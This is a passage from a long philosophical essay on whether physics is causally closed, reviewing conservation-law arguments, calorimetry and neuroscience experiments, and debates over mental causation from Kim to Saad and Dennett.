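Even if brains conserve energy and momentum, causal closure does not follow. Papineau at first expected it to, but came to accept that mental forces could conserve energy if they obeyed strict laws.

Pitts objects that, by the converse theorem, a mental influence could leave energy conserved only if it were the same everywhere and always. But a force can vary while its law stays the same. The force between two magnets changes as they move, and it is absent where there are no magnets, yet energy is conserved. A mental force would be similar if it arose by a fixed law whenever matter formed a certain arrangement. Pitts's objection works against a mind that the laws leave free to act when it chooses, but the forces Papineau has in mind, like those of the Victorians, follow fixed laws. To satisfy the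 continuity equation, such a force would still need something like a field to carry its energy from place to place, and Carroll's limits on unknown fields would apply to it.

Papineau therefore combines the conservation laws with the evidence against special forces. Gibb (2010), in *Causal Closure Principles and the Laws of Conservation of Energy and Momentum*, argues that this is still not enough. Gibb (2015), in *Physical Determinability*, sets out the full argument with the two premises that she thinks Papineau leaves unstated, the third and fourth below:

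1. Every physical system conserves energy and momentum or is part of a larger system that does.
2. There is no non-physical energy.
3. Nothing can redistribute energy or momentum without supplying some.
4. Something non-physical could help to determine a physical effect only by changing the amount of energy or momentum in a system or by redistributing it.

Only with all four, Gibb argues, can one conclude that earlier physical events fully determine every physical effect.

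Broad's proposal requires the third premise to be false. The local form of the conservation laws partly supports this premise, since it excludes redistribution at a distance and requires every deflected particle to pass its momentum to something nearby. But it does not exclude every case. When one billiard ball hits another, the two can move off in many different pairs of directions with the same total energy and momentum. The forces between the balls, not the conservation laws, determine which pair occurs. If a mind could select among such outcomes, energy and momentum would still be conserved. In a theory with a Lagrangian, the converse of Noether's theorem excludes a mind that does this by altering the forces at particular moments, but that result depends on the whole framework of the theory and not just on the conservation of energy and momentum.

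Gibb herself denies the fourth premise, since in her double-prevention model a desire helps to determine a movement without acting on anything physical.

*Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* makes the same point with invented substances. It describes a world physically identical to ours that also contains ectoplasm, which is always about to stop billiard balls, and "prevectoplasm", which always prevents it from doing so. When a cue ball strikes the eight ball in that world, the eight ball rolls into the pocket exactly as it would in ours, and no conservation law is violated. Yet without the prevectoplasm, the ectoplasm would have stopped the eight ball. So if a cause is anything that makes a difference, the prevectoplasm is a non-physical cause of the ball's reaching the pocket. Tiehen concludes that no collection of physical truths, including the conservation laws, logically implies closure.

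As with Gibb's vase, a defender of closure can fall back on closure under law, which is true in the ectoplasm world because the physical state of the table fixes where the ball goes. The example therefore does not help a dualist who wants the mind to change what happens. But it does show that inferring closure from conservation requires a further premise about causes. One could support that premise by pointing out that scientists have explained many effects through changes in the distribution of energy. However, this would be another induction from past successes, which the conservation laws were supposed to make unnecessary.

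### What survives

The objection does succeed against one common kind of dualist, who holds that an independent mind pushes on neurons and that energy and momentum are conserved at every point in the brain. These claims are incompatible within classical physics. Such a dualist has to give up one of them, appeal to quantum mechanics, or adopt a view like Gibb's, in which the mind never acts on matter.

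A dualist who gives up conservation must predict that, somewhere in the brain, matter gains or loses energy or momentum that no physical neighbour has supplied or received. The prediction is weak as it stands, because the theory sets no minimum amount. If Maxwell was right about the trigger, the amount could be far too small to detect by measuring the heat a whole body gives off.

Cucu and Pitts doubt that adding up energy would ever be a good way to test for a soul, because energy and its flow must be calculated from the rates at which many other quantities change. They think it would be simpler to study the neurons involved in voluntary action and see whether physical causes fully account for their activity. Cucu thinks there is probably a conspicuous gap in those causes, which an immaterial mind might fill. Noether's theorem gives no reason either to expect such a gap or to rule one out.

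## What measurements of bodies and brains have shown

Physiologists could measure the heat of a whole animal long before they could record from a single nerve cell, so the first tests were about energy. In the early 1890s the German physiologist Max Rubner kept dogs in a calorimeter, a chamber that measures the heat an animal gives off. He also used chemical analyses to calculate how much energy the dogs got from their food and from their own tissues. Over 45 days, during which the dogs fasted or ate meat or fat, the total heat matched the total energy to within half a per cent.

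### A man in a copper box

The chemist Wilbur Atwater and the physicist Edward Rosa built a calorimeter for people at Wesleyan University in Connecticut. Sherman's *Calorimeter Experiments* describes a copper chamber about 7 feet long, 4 feet wide and 6½ feet high, with a folding bed, a chair and a table. Cold water running through a pipe near the ceiling carried away the heat, and the operators checked the walls for leaks every four minutes, day and night.

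Atwater and Rosa first tested the chamber with electric heaters, as they report in *A New Respiration Calorimeter and Experiments on the Conservation of Energy* (1899). In one run they put in 1,253.1 kilocalories and recovered 1,250.9. They also left a small lamp burning at about 4 watts for six hours, and recovered 21.37 of its 21.48 kilocalories.

In January 1898 a man spent four days in the chamber, mostly reading and sleeping. His average daily energy accounts were as follows.

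| Item | Kilocalories |
|---|---|
| Food eaten | 2,717 |
| Left unburned in faeces and urine | −291 |
| Stored as body fat | −171 |
| Obtained by burning body protein | +20 |
| Heat expected | 2,275 |
| Heat measured | 2,310 |

The man gave off 35 kilocalories a day more than expected, an excess of 1.5 per cent. In an earlier experiment, in which a man pedalled a stationary bicycle, the measured heat was 2.7 per cent less than expected, so the excess gives little support to the idea that the mind adds energy to the body. Part of the excess may also come from the value Atwater and Rosa assumed for the heat needed to evaporate a gram of water, since about a quarter of the man's heat left the chamber in water vapour. Another value they considered would have removed about a fifth of the excess. They concluded that they had come reasonably near to demonstrating that energy is conserved in the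 human body, but had not completely demonstrated it.

In *A Respiration Calorimeter with Appliances for the Direct Determination of Oxygen*, Atwater and Benedict (1905) describe an improved chamber that could also measure how much oxygen a person used. By then they had run 22 experiments in it with five people, for a total of 60 days. On the day they report in detail, the subject gave off 2,113 kilocalories, 1.2 per cent more than the expected 2,088.

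### Does thinking produce heat?

Francis Benedict later used the calorimeter to test whether mental effort changes how much energy a body uses. He had 22 students sit their mid-year examinations inside it (Benedict, 1910, *The Influence of Mental and Muscular Work on Nutritive Processes*). On another day each student returned for the same length of time and copied out text, so that both sessions involved writing.

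Several students said they had sweated freely and felt under great strain. Yet on average the students gave off 98.8 kilocalories an hour during the examinations and 98.4 while copying. Their oxygen use differed more, at 27.3 grams an hour against 25.9. Burning food with that much extra oxygen would normally release nearly 5 kilocalories, but the heat they gave off rose by only 0.4. The mismatch suggests that the figures are less precise than they look. Benedict concluded that mental work has no appreciable effect on the body's energy use.

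Later research has not overturned this for the body as a whole. *Adipose tissue and sustainable development* describes a study at Laval University in which a demanding reading and writing task made no important difference to the energy students used, although they ate 229 kilocalories more at a buffet afterwards. Researchers still disagree about the brain itself. *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* reports that some think the brain uses energy at a constant rate however hard someone is thinking, while brain scans suggest that particular regions use more during mental tasks.

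These measurements don't show whether a non-physical mind adds energy to the brain. Benedict's students chose to move their pens in both sessions, so any energy their minds added would have been present in both, and comparing the sessions would cancel most of it.

### How much could a calorimeter miss?

The whole-body balance is the better test, but its margin of error is enormous compared with what a mind would need. Peter Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, estimated that one impulse in a human cortical neuron, including its effects on other cells, uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the body's energy-carrying molecule. That is roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules. Atwater and Rosa's discrepancy of 35 kilocalories a day is about 1.7 watts, so the number of impulses it could pay for is

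1.7 ÷ (2 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 8 billion per second.

Even Rubner's half a per cent, applied to a person, would leave room for almost 3 billion. A mind that only triggered neurons already close to firing would need far less energy per neuron, since the cell supplies the rest.

Errors in analysing the food and estimating how much fat the man had gained limited the experiment more than the chamber did, as the lamp shows. These errors hid a steady 1.7 watts that would have been easy to notice in an empty chamber. Better calorimeters would not help much, because noticing the energy of one extra impulse each second in a brain that uses about 20 watts would require balancing the brain's energy to one part in 100 billion.

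Calorimetry counts against a vital force that supplies a noticeable share of the body's energy, an idea that some nineteenth-century physiologists could take seriously. It has little bearing on whether a mind could use a tiny amount of energy to trigger the release of much more energy already stored in the body.

### The nerve impulse

Johannes Müller, who believed that special forces act in living things, doubted that anyone would ever measure the speed of a nerve impulse. His student Helmholtz measured it in frogs around 1850. A century later, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley calculated the speed of a nerve impulse in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction and excitation in nerve* (1952).

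They worked with a giant nerve fibre from the squid, which is thick enough to take a wire down the middle. Normally the voltage across the fibre's membrane and the flow of ions through it affect each other so quickly that it is hard to separate them. Hodgkin and Huxley used an electronic circuit to hold the voltage at a chosen value and measured the current that flowed. By repeating this at many voltages, and changing the amount of sodium outside the fibre, they found how easily sodium and potassium ions pass through the membrane at each voltage and how quickly this changes. They summarised the results in the equation

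I = C dV/dt + g_K n⁴(V − V_K) + g_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + g_L(V − V_L).

I is the total current through a patch of membrane, V is the voltage and C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The other three terms are the currents carried by potassium, by sodium and by a small leak of other ions. In each, g is the greatest ease with which the ions can pass, and the voltage with a subscript is the one at which their net flow stops. The quantities n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and represent how far the pathways for the ions are open. Each follows a rule of the same form, such as

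dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn,

where α and β are the rates of opening and closing, which depend on the voltage.

An impulse starts when a small rise in voltage lets sodium into the nerve fibre, which raises the voltage further and lets in more sodium. Then the sodium pathways shut, potassium flows out and the voltage falls again. Meanwhile, current spreads along the fibre and starts the same process in the next stretch. To calculate the impulse's speed, Huxley had to guess a value and work through the equations on a hand-cranked calculating machine. If the guess was wrong, the calculated voltage diverged towards infinity instead of returning to rest. The value that worked was 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2.

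Hodgkin and Huxley's prediction of the nerve impulse's speed was 11 per cent too low, but they had not adjusted anything to fit the measured speed. They had taken their numbers from experiments in which an electrical circuit prevented impulses. If a further force had been important in carrying the impulse, there would have been no reason to expect the calculation to come so close.

An interactionist dualist can accept all of this, as well as similar work on mammalian brain tissue, because nobody supposed that a soul was acting on a dissected squid fibre or a slice of cortex. Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, repeatedly injected the same fluctuating current into neurons in slices of rat cortex, and the neurons fired at the same moments each time, to within about a millisecond. This is evidence that a cortical neuron responds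 reliably to its physical inputs when it is outside a living animal. The experiments don't show whether it does so in a person who is making a decision, but they give researchers a baseline for comparison.

### A model of a fly's brain

Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled nearly the whole brain of a fruit fly. They built the model from a connectome, a wiring diagram of every neuron and its connections, which other researchers had traced from microscope images of one fly. The model contains over 125,000 neurons and about 50 million connections.

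The neurons in Shiu and colleagues' model of the fly brain are much simpler than Hodgkin and Huxley's. Each has a voltage that drifts back towards rest, and it fires if that voltage reaches a threshold. When a neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of each neuron it connects to, depending on its chemical transmitter. The size of the change is proportional to the number of connections between the two neurons. When Shiu and colleagues switched on the neurons that detect sugar, activity spread through the model to the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. They then used the model to predict which other neurons would respond to tastes or make a fly start feeding, and checked the predictions in living flies by recording from those neurons, activating them with light or silencing them. About 91 per cent of the predictions were correct.

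The model does surprisingly well for one so crude. It leaves out hormones, the shapes of the neurons and most of the chemistry that changes a fly's behaviour when it is hungry, and its neurons are silent until someone stimulates them. These omissions are the obvious possible causes of its errors. However, the model mostly predicts whether a neuron responds or a behaviour starts, not the exact time of each impulse, so a small extra influence on the fly's neurons could have gone unnoticed.

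Later models extend the approach to movement. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking* (2025), Pugliese and colleagues simulated the fly's nerve cord, which does roughly the job of a spinal cord. A steady signal from the brain was enough to produce rhythmic activity in the leg motor neurons, and they traced the rhythm to a circuit that needs only three kinds of cell. In 2026 the company Eon Systems connected Shiu's model to a simulated fly body that walks, grooms and feeds. Separate controllers, rather than the wiring diagram, produce the detailed leg movements, so the simulation is less informative about the brain than it looks.

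These findings are still far from explaining human behaviour. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as a fly's, and the largest detailed map of human brain tissue published by 2024 covered about a cubic millimetre of cortex. A wiring diagram is not always enough, either. *The Causal Efficacy of Consciousness* quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who calls it the "dirty secret" of his field that there was still no complete dynamic model of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. The worm has only 302 nerve cells, and researchers had known its wiring for decades.

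### The timing of decisions

Experiments on voluntary movement seem more relevant. Benjamin Libet and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act in Relation to Onset of Cerebral Activity*, asked volunteers to flex a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it while watching a spot circle a clock face. The volunteers afterwards reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity before a movement that is visible only after averaging many trials. For unplanned movements, it began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, while the volunteers reported feeling the urge only about 200 milliseconds before.

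Many people have inferred that the brain decides before the person does. Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene (2012) proposed a different explanation in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*. In their model, activity x in the brain changes over each short interval Δt by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt,

where I is a weak, steady push from the instruction to move at some point, k is the rate at which activity leaks away, ξ is a random number and c is the size of the random fluctuations. The person moves when x crosses a threshold. The push alone is too weak to get there, so the exact moment depends on a chance upward fluctuation. Researchers who line up their recordings by the moment of movement are selecting the times when x happened to be rising. The average then slopes gently upwards, even though nothing was decided when the slope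 began.

If brain activity drifts up and down all the time, people should respond fastest to a signal when their activity already happens to be high. To test this, researchers interrupted waiting volunteers with clicks and asked them to move as fast as possible when they heard one. The fastest responses did follow a slow build-up resembling the readiness potential, although the volunteers could not have known when the click would come.

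Neither experiment tests closure. Libet's result concerns the order of two events, whereas closure requires physical causes to be sufficient. The readiness potential could come first and still be insufficient without a non-physical cause. A dualist could also say that the mind starts the build-up and that people become aware of this only later. If the urge had come first, a physicalist could have replied that the urge was a brain event that scalp electrodes had missed.

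Schurger's model does not settle the question either, because its random term stands for everything the model does not explain. A physiologist will assume that the random fluctuations come from ion channels and the background activity of other neurons, while a dualist could attribute them to the will. Deciding between these views would require finding out whether physical causes account for the fluctuations.

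### Do physiologists find only what they look for?

*The Causal Efficacy of Consciousness* makes the same objection as Buhler, that scientists find only physical causes because they look for nothing else. It also quotes the philosopher Laurence BonJour, who argues that no feasible investigation could establish that non-material causes never affect human bodies, "even in small and subtle ways".

The reply to Buhler was that a search for physical causes can fail, and calorimetry is a good example. Atwater and Rosa explicitly asked whether the conservation of energy applies to living organisms, and they could test this without detecting a soul directly. If a mind had been supplying a tenth of the man's energy, his measured output would have exceeded the energy he got from physical sources by more than 200 kilocalories a day, whatever they thought the cause was.

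As BonJour points out, no experiment can show that an influence is exactly zero. But experimenters can set an upper limit on it, as particle physicists do for unknown forces, and then lower that limit. The limits set for the brain so far are loose.

No experiment could detect a non-physical cause that always accompanied a physical one. The article takes this possibility from Lowe, who describes a decision that never occurs without its accompanying brain events. But such a cause is compatible with closure under law. Only a mind that could have acted differently in the same physical circumstances would leave evidence that an experiment could find.

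### How to look for a violation

Cucu and Pitts recommend studying neurons instead of measuring energy. In one possible experiment, a volunteer who already has electrodes in the motor cortex for medical reasons waits for a signal. Each time, a randomising device tells them either to clench a fist or to stay still.

1. From recordings made while the volunteer rests or sleeps, the experimenters build a model that gives a neuron's chance of firing from its physical inputs.
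2. They record those inputs during the trials and calculate the chance p that the neuron will fire in a short interval before each possible movement.
3. They compare p with how often the neuron actually fires, separately for the trials with and without a clenched fist.

If closure is true and the model is right, the difference should average zero in both groups. If the neuron fires more often than p, but only when the volunteer intends to clench a fist, the model is missing something.

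The random instruction avoids the selection effect that Schurger and colleagues identified. If the volunteer moved at will and the experimenters looked back from each movement, they would select moments when neurons had by chance fired more than usual. They would then find excess firing even if physics were causally closed.

An excess would not immediately refute closure either, since the model might have left out a physical input. A cortical neuron receives thousands of connections, and no current method can record all of them in a living person. Experimenters could narrow the possibilities by blocking the connections to one neuron with a drug, probably in a trained animal first. If the neuron kept responding to intentions after losing these inputs, and experimenters had also ruled out electric fields from neighbouring cells and chemicals in the surrounding fluid, its response would be very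 hard to explain physically.

How precise would the test need to be? Suppose the mind changes the chance of firing by an amount δ. For the change to stand out from random variation by five standard errors, the strict level that particle physicists use, the number of trials must be about

N = 25p(1 − p)/δ².

If the mind raised the chance from 50 to 60 per cent, as in Papineau's example of the atom, 625 trials would be enough to detect the change. But a mind could spread its influence over many cells. Take a million neurons that fire independently, each with a chance of one half. Raising each chance by only 0.0005 would increase the total number that fire by 500, which is as large as its usual random variation and might well be enough to change a decision. Detecting that change in one neuron would take 25 million trials, or about eight years of continuous testing at one trial every ten seconds.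 Recording from a thousand of these neurons at once would reduce this to 25,000 trials, or about 70 hours.

The main obstacle is the model's accuracy rather than the number of trials. The model would have to predict each neuron's chance of firing with an average error well below 0.0005, and nobody can do that for a neuron in a working human brain. An influence as large as 10 percentage points on single cells would be much easier to find or exclude, and a first experiment could look for one of that size.

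## Can beliefs and desires cause behaviour if physics is closed?

Suppose experimenters ran such a test and found that physical inputs accounted for the activity of every neuron they recorded. Would people's wishes still affect what they did? For example, Anna wants a taxi, sees one coming and raises her arm. Almost anyone would say that her arm went up because she wanted a taxi. But if physics is closed, activity in her brain and nerves was already enough to raise it.

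According to the causal argument, the desire is one of the physical causes, so there is no conflict. In *The Causal Closure Argument is No Threat to Non-Reductive Physicalism*, Menzies (2015) sets out Papineau's version, which applies to Anna as follows.

1. Anna's desire for a taxi causes her arm to rise.
2. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. In this case, it is a state of Anna's brain.
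3. Movements like this one do not routinely have two separate causes, each sufficient without the other.
4. So Anna's desire is that state of her brain.

The conclusion applies only to mental events that have physical effects. Saad (2024) points out in *Grounding Causal Closure or Something Near Enough* that other mental events could still be non-physical. Concluding that the whole mind is physical requires a further premise, such as that all mental events are physical if some are.

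The strength of the conclusion also depends on what an event is. Kim took an event to be an object's having a property at a time. On his view, the desire and the brain state are one event only if wanting a taxi and being in that brain state are the same property. Davidson allowed a single event to have both a mental and a physical property, which makes the conclusion easier to accept. But as *Recent Work on Mental Causation* explains, the problem then returns as a question about properties, namely whether the event raised Anna's arm because it was a desire for a taxi or only because certain neurons fired.

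### If the desire is physical

The simplest response is to accept the conclusion. On this view, wanting a taxi is being in a certain brain state, so asking which of the two raised the arm is like asking whether water or H₂O put out a fire. *Grounding Causal Closure* observes that even critics of this identity theory generally concede that it can explain how mental states cause behaviour.

Their usual objection is that an android or an alien without neurons could also want a taxi. An identity theorist can answer that wanting a taxi is one physical state in people and another in aliens. But the exact pattern of neural firing probably differs between any two people who want a taxi, and even between two occasions on which Anna wants one. If each case has to be identified with a different physical state, it is unclear what people who want taxis have in common.

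Most physicalists therefore prefer to say that the brain state realises the desire. Being in that state is enough for Anna to want a taxi, but she could have wanted one while in a slightly different state. Kim argued against this position for over two decades. According to his exclusion principle, an event cannot have more than one sufficient cause at a given time, except in genuine cases of overdetermination, such as when a man is hit by two bullets, either of which would have killed him. He called the principle "virtually an analytic truth". So if Anna's brain state is sufficient for the movement, and the movement is not overdetermined, a desire distinct from that state does not cause it.

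Kim applied similar reasoning to causes within the mind. Suppose Anna's desire leads her to decide to wait at the corner. A brain state realises that decision, and given that state, she would have made the decision whatever had happened earlier. So her desire can cause the decision only by causing that brain state, but the brain state already has a sufficient physical cause.

This reasoning seems to apply to everything above the level of fundamental physics. If it is sound, frost never causes a pipe to burst, because the physical particles involved are already a sufficient cause. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a reason to reject Kim's argument or to doubt that higher-level causes exist. Most people are surely more confident that frost bursts pipes than that the exclusion principle is true.

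The most popular reply is that causes compete only when they are independent. Either bullet could have hit the man without the other, but if physicalism is true, Anna could not have been in exactly that brain state without wanting a taxi. On Sydney Shoemaker's account of this dependence, a physical property realises a mental one when the mental property has some, but not all, of the physical property's causal powers. Anna's brain state can raise her arm and can also affect a brain scanner in a particular way. Her desire shares the first power but not the second. Because the desire and the brain state share a single power to raise her arm, they are not two separate causes of its rising.

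John Heil suspects that such replies confuse levels of description with levels of reality. "Desire" and "firing neurons" may be two ways of describing one state. If so, the replies show that describing people by their desires is useful, but not that desires have a causal role of their own. A physicalist could accept this, although it is closer to the identity theory than many physicalists intend.

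### If the desire is not physical

Epiphenomenalists reject the first premise. On their view, Anna's feeling of wanting a taxi does not cause her arm to rise. Kim accepted this for part of the mind. Ney explains that he thought the felt qualities of experience have no physical effects because they do not reduce to anything physical.

This is easier to believe about feelings than about desires. A desire for a taxi is at least partly a readiness to do whatever will get one, and neurons can produce that readiness. But the view has serious consequences even for feelings. If the unpleasant feeling of wet clothes has no effects, it is not why Anna complains about the rain, and it is hard to see how she could know that she has it. The match between unpleasant feelings and harmful events leads to a further objection, based on evolution.

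Others reject the third premise. They say that the desire is non-physical, and that the desire and the brain state would each have been enough to raise the arm. The weak form of closure allows this, but it makes every deliberate movement a coincidence. If two gunmen always hit the same victim at the same instant, nobody would believe they were unconnected. *A dualist theory of experience* also argues that separate contributions normally add up, so we would expect two causes to have more effect than one.

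Physicalists may face a similar charge about ordinary objects. Bernstein, in *Overdetermination Underdetermined*, mentions Trenton Merricks's argument that if such objects exist, they and their parts systematically overdetermine the same effects. For example, a ball and its particles would both cause a window to break. Physicalists can answer that the ball depends on its particles for everything it does. Dualists cannot say quite the same about desires, because they deny that anything in the brain makes up a desire. They can say that brain states produce desires by a law of nature, so the two do not occur together by coincidence. But the brain state could still have occurred without the desire if that law had been different. *Recent Work on Mental Causation* reports that Thomas Kroedel thinks dualists may reject the exclusion principle too.

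According to Ney, closure rules out even one case of overdetermination by something non-physical. Suppose Billy and Suzy each throw a rock at a window, and either rock would have broken it. A full account of why the window broke has to include both throws. Similarly, if a non-physical desire overdetermined an arm movement, a full account of the movement would have to include something non-physical.

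This follows if closure means that every physical event has a *complete* physical explanation, as Ney words it here, but not if it means only that every physical effect has a *sufficient* physical cause, since Billy's throw was sufficient too. Ney accepts that her version makes the third premise a consequence of closure, which was Lowe's complaint about the strong form. Her version also requires more evidence, because finding one sufficient cause does not show that there is no other.

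Russellian monists hold that experience is part of the inner nature of the matter in Anna's brain, so it can help raise her arm even if closure is true. But nobody has explained how the inner natures of countless particles combine into one person's wish for a taxi. Carroll's iron table example also applies, since matter with a different inner nature but the same physical behaviour would have raised the arm in the same way.

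Interactionist dualists reject the second premise. They can accept Anna's account of herself as literally true because, in their view, her desire changes what happens in her brain. This view usually implies that some neurons behave differently from how their physical circumstances would lead us to expect, and nobody has found such a neuron.

### The pigeon that pecks at red

All the responses so far treat Anna's brain state as a cause of her movement. An example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo casts doubt on this. A pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things is shown a crimson target, and it pecks. The target's being crimson was sufficient for the pecking, so by the exclusion principle the crimson caused it and the redness did not. But the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet target. The redness seems the better candidate for the cause because it is proportional to the effect,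 meaning that it includes what mattered and leaves out what did not.

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turn this idea into a definition. F causes G if two conditions hold in all relevantly similar situations:

- if F is present, G is present;
- if F is absent, G is absent.

Suppose a drug cures patients at any dose of 150 milligrams or more, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150. "More than 50 milligrams" fails the first condition, because a patient who takes 100 stays ill. "Exactly 150 milligrams" fails the second, because 200 would also have worked. The cause of the recovery is a dose of at least 150 milligrams.

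They apply the definition to an experiment on monkeys. Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded from individual neurons in a brain region that encodes plans to reach. A program used how often these neurons fired to predict, with 67.5 per cent accuracy, which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. Guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. Many different sequences of impulses have the same average rate, so many detailed brain states can realise the same intention.

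Let N be Anna's exact brain state, down to the timing of each impulse. If she had not been in N, she would probably have been in a slightly different state that also realised her desire, and her arm would still have gone up. So N fails the second condition. Her desire meets both, because if she had not wanted a taxi, she would have kept her arm down. On this account, the desire caused the movement and N did not. List and Menzies call this "downwards exclusion", because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one.

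Menzies uses this result against the causal argument, which he thinks fails however one reads closure. If a "sufficient cause" is simply a state that guarantees the effect, given the laws of nature, then N is a sufficient cause but not a genuine one, much as a man's taking contraceptive pills guarantees that he will not become pregnant but does not cause it. On this reading, all three premises can be true even if the desire is not N, because the movement has only one genuine cause. If closure instead means that every physical effect has a difference-making physical cause, the argument is valid but closure is false, because N is the most likely physical cause of the movement and is not a difference-making one.

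The second half of this is less convincing, because N is not the only physical candidate. Menzies considers another, a long list of all the brain states that would realise the desire, joined by "or", but replies that such a mixed list need not be a physical property. Andersen's experiment suggests a better candidate, the overall pattern of firing rates. This pattern is not a mixed list, and it is physical in Papineau's sense, since one can measure it without mentioning intentions. If Anna's brain had not had roughly that pattern, her arm would have stayed down. So the pattern also meets both conditions, and the movement has a physical cause. List and Menzies themselves show that causes at two levels can coexist in some systems.

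Kim would reject the definition, because he thought of causing an effect as producing it. List and Menzies reply that nobody has made this idea of production clear, whereas experimenters know how to test whether one thing makes a difference to another. Closure under law holds on either view, because N and the laws guarantee that the arm goes up.

### Is the argument circular?

Tiehen's closure principle about unicorns belongs to a complete parallel to the causal argument, which Saad sets out like this:

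1. Every physical effect has a cause that is not a unicorn.
2. Every event involving a unicorn causes a physical effect, such as a hoofprint.
3. Unicorns do not overdetermine physical effects.
4. So there are no unicorns.

The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the argument does not show that unicorns would have trouble making hoofprints. If there were unicorns, they would make hoofprints, and the first premise would be false.

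*Grounding Causal Closure* also claims that if there were non-physical desires, they would make people's arms rise, and closure would be false. Papineau thinks they would instead be "danglers", which have causes but no effects. To support that view, he needs a basis for closure that would still hold if dualism were true.

Tiehen argues that finding an explanation of closure independent of physicalism would create a different problem. Physicalism already entails closure, so closure would have two separate explanations. Physicalists who object to the idea that an arm movement has two sufficient causes should object to this too.

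Ney has several good replies. She doubts that physicalism explains closure at all, since physicalism is not a claim about causes. She also points out that a fact can have two explanations without any mystery. For example, Tiehen and Ney are both philosophers, and either fact is enough to explain why it is true that someone is a philosopher. Finally, the third premise concerns non-physical causes of physical events, so it does not apply to closure, which is not a physical event.

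The remaining question is what supports closure apart from physicalism. Ney appeals to the physical laws but accepts that open questions remain about how scientific results establish closure. The hoofprint example suggests how such results could support it. Suppose a naturalist followed every trail in a forest and found a horse at the end of each one. She would have evidence about what makes hoofprints there before she had formed any opinion about unicorns, and that evidence would give her good reason to doubt that any live in the forest. Physiologists have similarly traced many causal chains through nerves and muscles, though not yet all the way through a human decision. The causal argument is therefore not circular if it relies on their findings.

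But the trails do not show that a unicorn would have left no prints. Similarly, the physiologists' findings are evidence that no non-physical desires move bodies. Tiehen challenges the further claim that such desires would be powerless if they existed, which the findings do not support.

Saad, who is a dualist, tries to help physicalists establish that further claim. He recommends a much weaker principle, Influence Closure, according to which every physical event that has any causal influence on it has some physical influence on it. Even a dualist should accept this, since nearby matter makes at least a small contribution to everything that happens in space and time. The principle would therefore be true whether or not dualism was. Saad combines it with two stronger premises:

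1. Every physical event with a causal influence has a physical influence.
2. Every mental event is sufficient to cause some physical event.
3. A physical event with a sufficient cause has no other influences.
4. So every mental event is physical.

Suppose Anna's desire is a sufficient cause of some event in her brain. By the first premise, that event has a physical cause, and by the third, that cause is not separate from her desire. So her desire is physical.

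Her desire is not sufficient to raise her arm, because she also needs working muscles. Saad answers that it may still be sufficient for its immediate effects, perhaps in a tiny region of the brain, or to change the probability of some event. Many interactionists could reply that the mind and the brain produce even those effects together. Saad suggests ways to strengthen the argument against interactionists, but only sketches the most ambitious one.

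The first and third premises are also in tension. The first is hard to deny because "influence" covers contributions of any size, including the slight influence of the Moon's gravity on the spark from a struck match. By the third premise, striking the match was then not a sufficient cause of the spark, and neither was anything else that left out the Moon. The same would be true of a desire and its effects in the brain, which makes the second premise very hard to believe. A narrower idea of influence would avoid this but would also make Influence Closure less obvious.

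### A dualism with no observable gaps

Saad's own theory, in *A dualist theory of experience*, is a form of interactionism that does not predict any strange neurons. Saad sets five conditions for it:

- experiences cause physical effects;
- no experiment could reveal a violation of closure;
- experiences do not generally overdetermine their effects;
- simple laws determine which physical states come with which experiences;
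- two systems with the same detailed functional organisation have the same experiences.

The theory depends on a distinction between guaranteeing an effect and causing it. When a major and a sergeant both order the troops to advance, the troops obey the major. The sergeant's order would have been enough, but the major's order pre-empts it. Saad calls the theory delegatory dualism because brain states delegate some of their causal work to experiences in a similar way.

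Suppose an urge to hail a taxi has the power to raise an arm, and Anna's brain state would raise her arm by default, that is, if no experience intervened. Under one fundamental law, when a physical state's default powers include the powers of an experience, anyone in that state also has the experience, so Anna feels the urge. Under a second law, the experience then produces the effects that it and the brain state have in common, and the brain state does not. The urge therefore raises Anna's arm, although the arm moves exactly as a physiologist would predict.

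If this is true, causal closure is false because the movement has no sufficient physical cause, though closure under law still holds because the brain state and the laws guarantee the movement. The theory explains why experiences match what people do. For example, Anna has an urge with the power to raise her arm because her brain state already had that power.

One might object that Saad arranged the laws to hide the violations of closure. Saad replies that the first law has another purpose, since it explains which experiences people have and why functional duplicates share them. The theory makes the same predictions as physicalism and epiphenomenalism, and Saad argues that this alone is no reason to reject it rather than them.

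But physicalism makes those predictions without the two extra laws, so its simplicity is a reason to prefer it. It is also doubtful that delegation gives people what they want from a mental cause, because Anna's arm would go up in exactly the same way if the second law failed and the brain state itself caused the movement. Still, the theory shows that successful predictions of how neurons behave support closure under law more directly than they support causal closure.

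### Explaining people by their reasons

If closure is true, the rise of Anna's arm has a physical cause, but it does not follow that physics best explains why she raised it.

The taxi driver sees Anna's arm go up and predicts that if he stops, she will get in, name a destination and pay. He can predict this without knowing anything about her neurons because he treats her as someone who has beliefs and desires and will do what makes sense in light of them. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. Someone taking the physical stance instead predicts what something will do from its physical state and the laws of physics. That method would in principle work on Anna too, but the driver would need to know her exact physical state and that of the whole street, and he could not finish the calculation in time to use it.

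Dennett gives a reason beyond convenience to prefer the intentional stance. He imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone, and argues that they would miss real patterns if they never thought of people as having beliefs and desires. Anna could have whistled, stepped into the road or used an app on her phone. These movements have little in common physically, but all of them are ways of getting a taxi. Her desire explains why she did something of that kind, and lets us predict that she will try again if the first taxi drives past. The physical account explains why her arm followed one exact path rather than a slightly different one.

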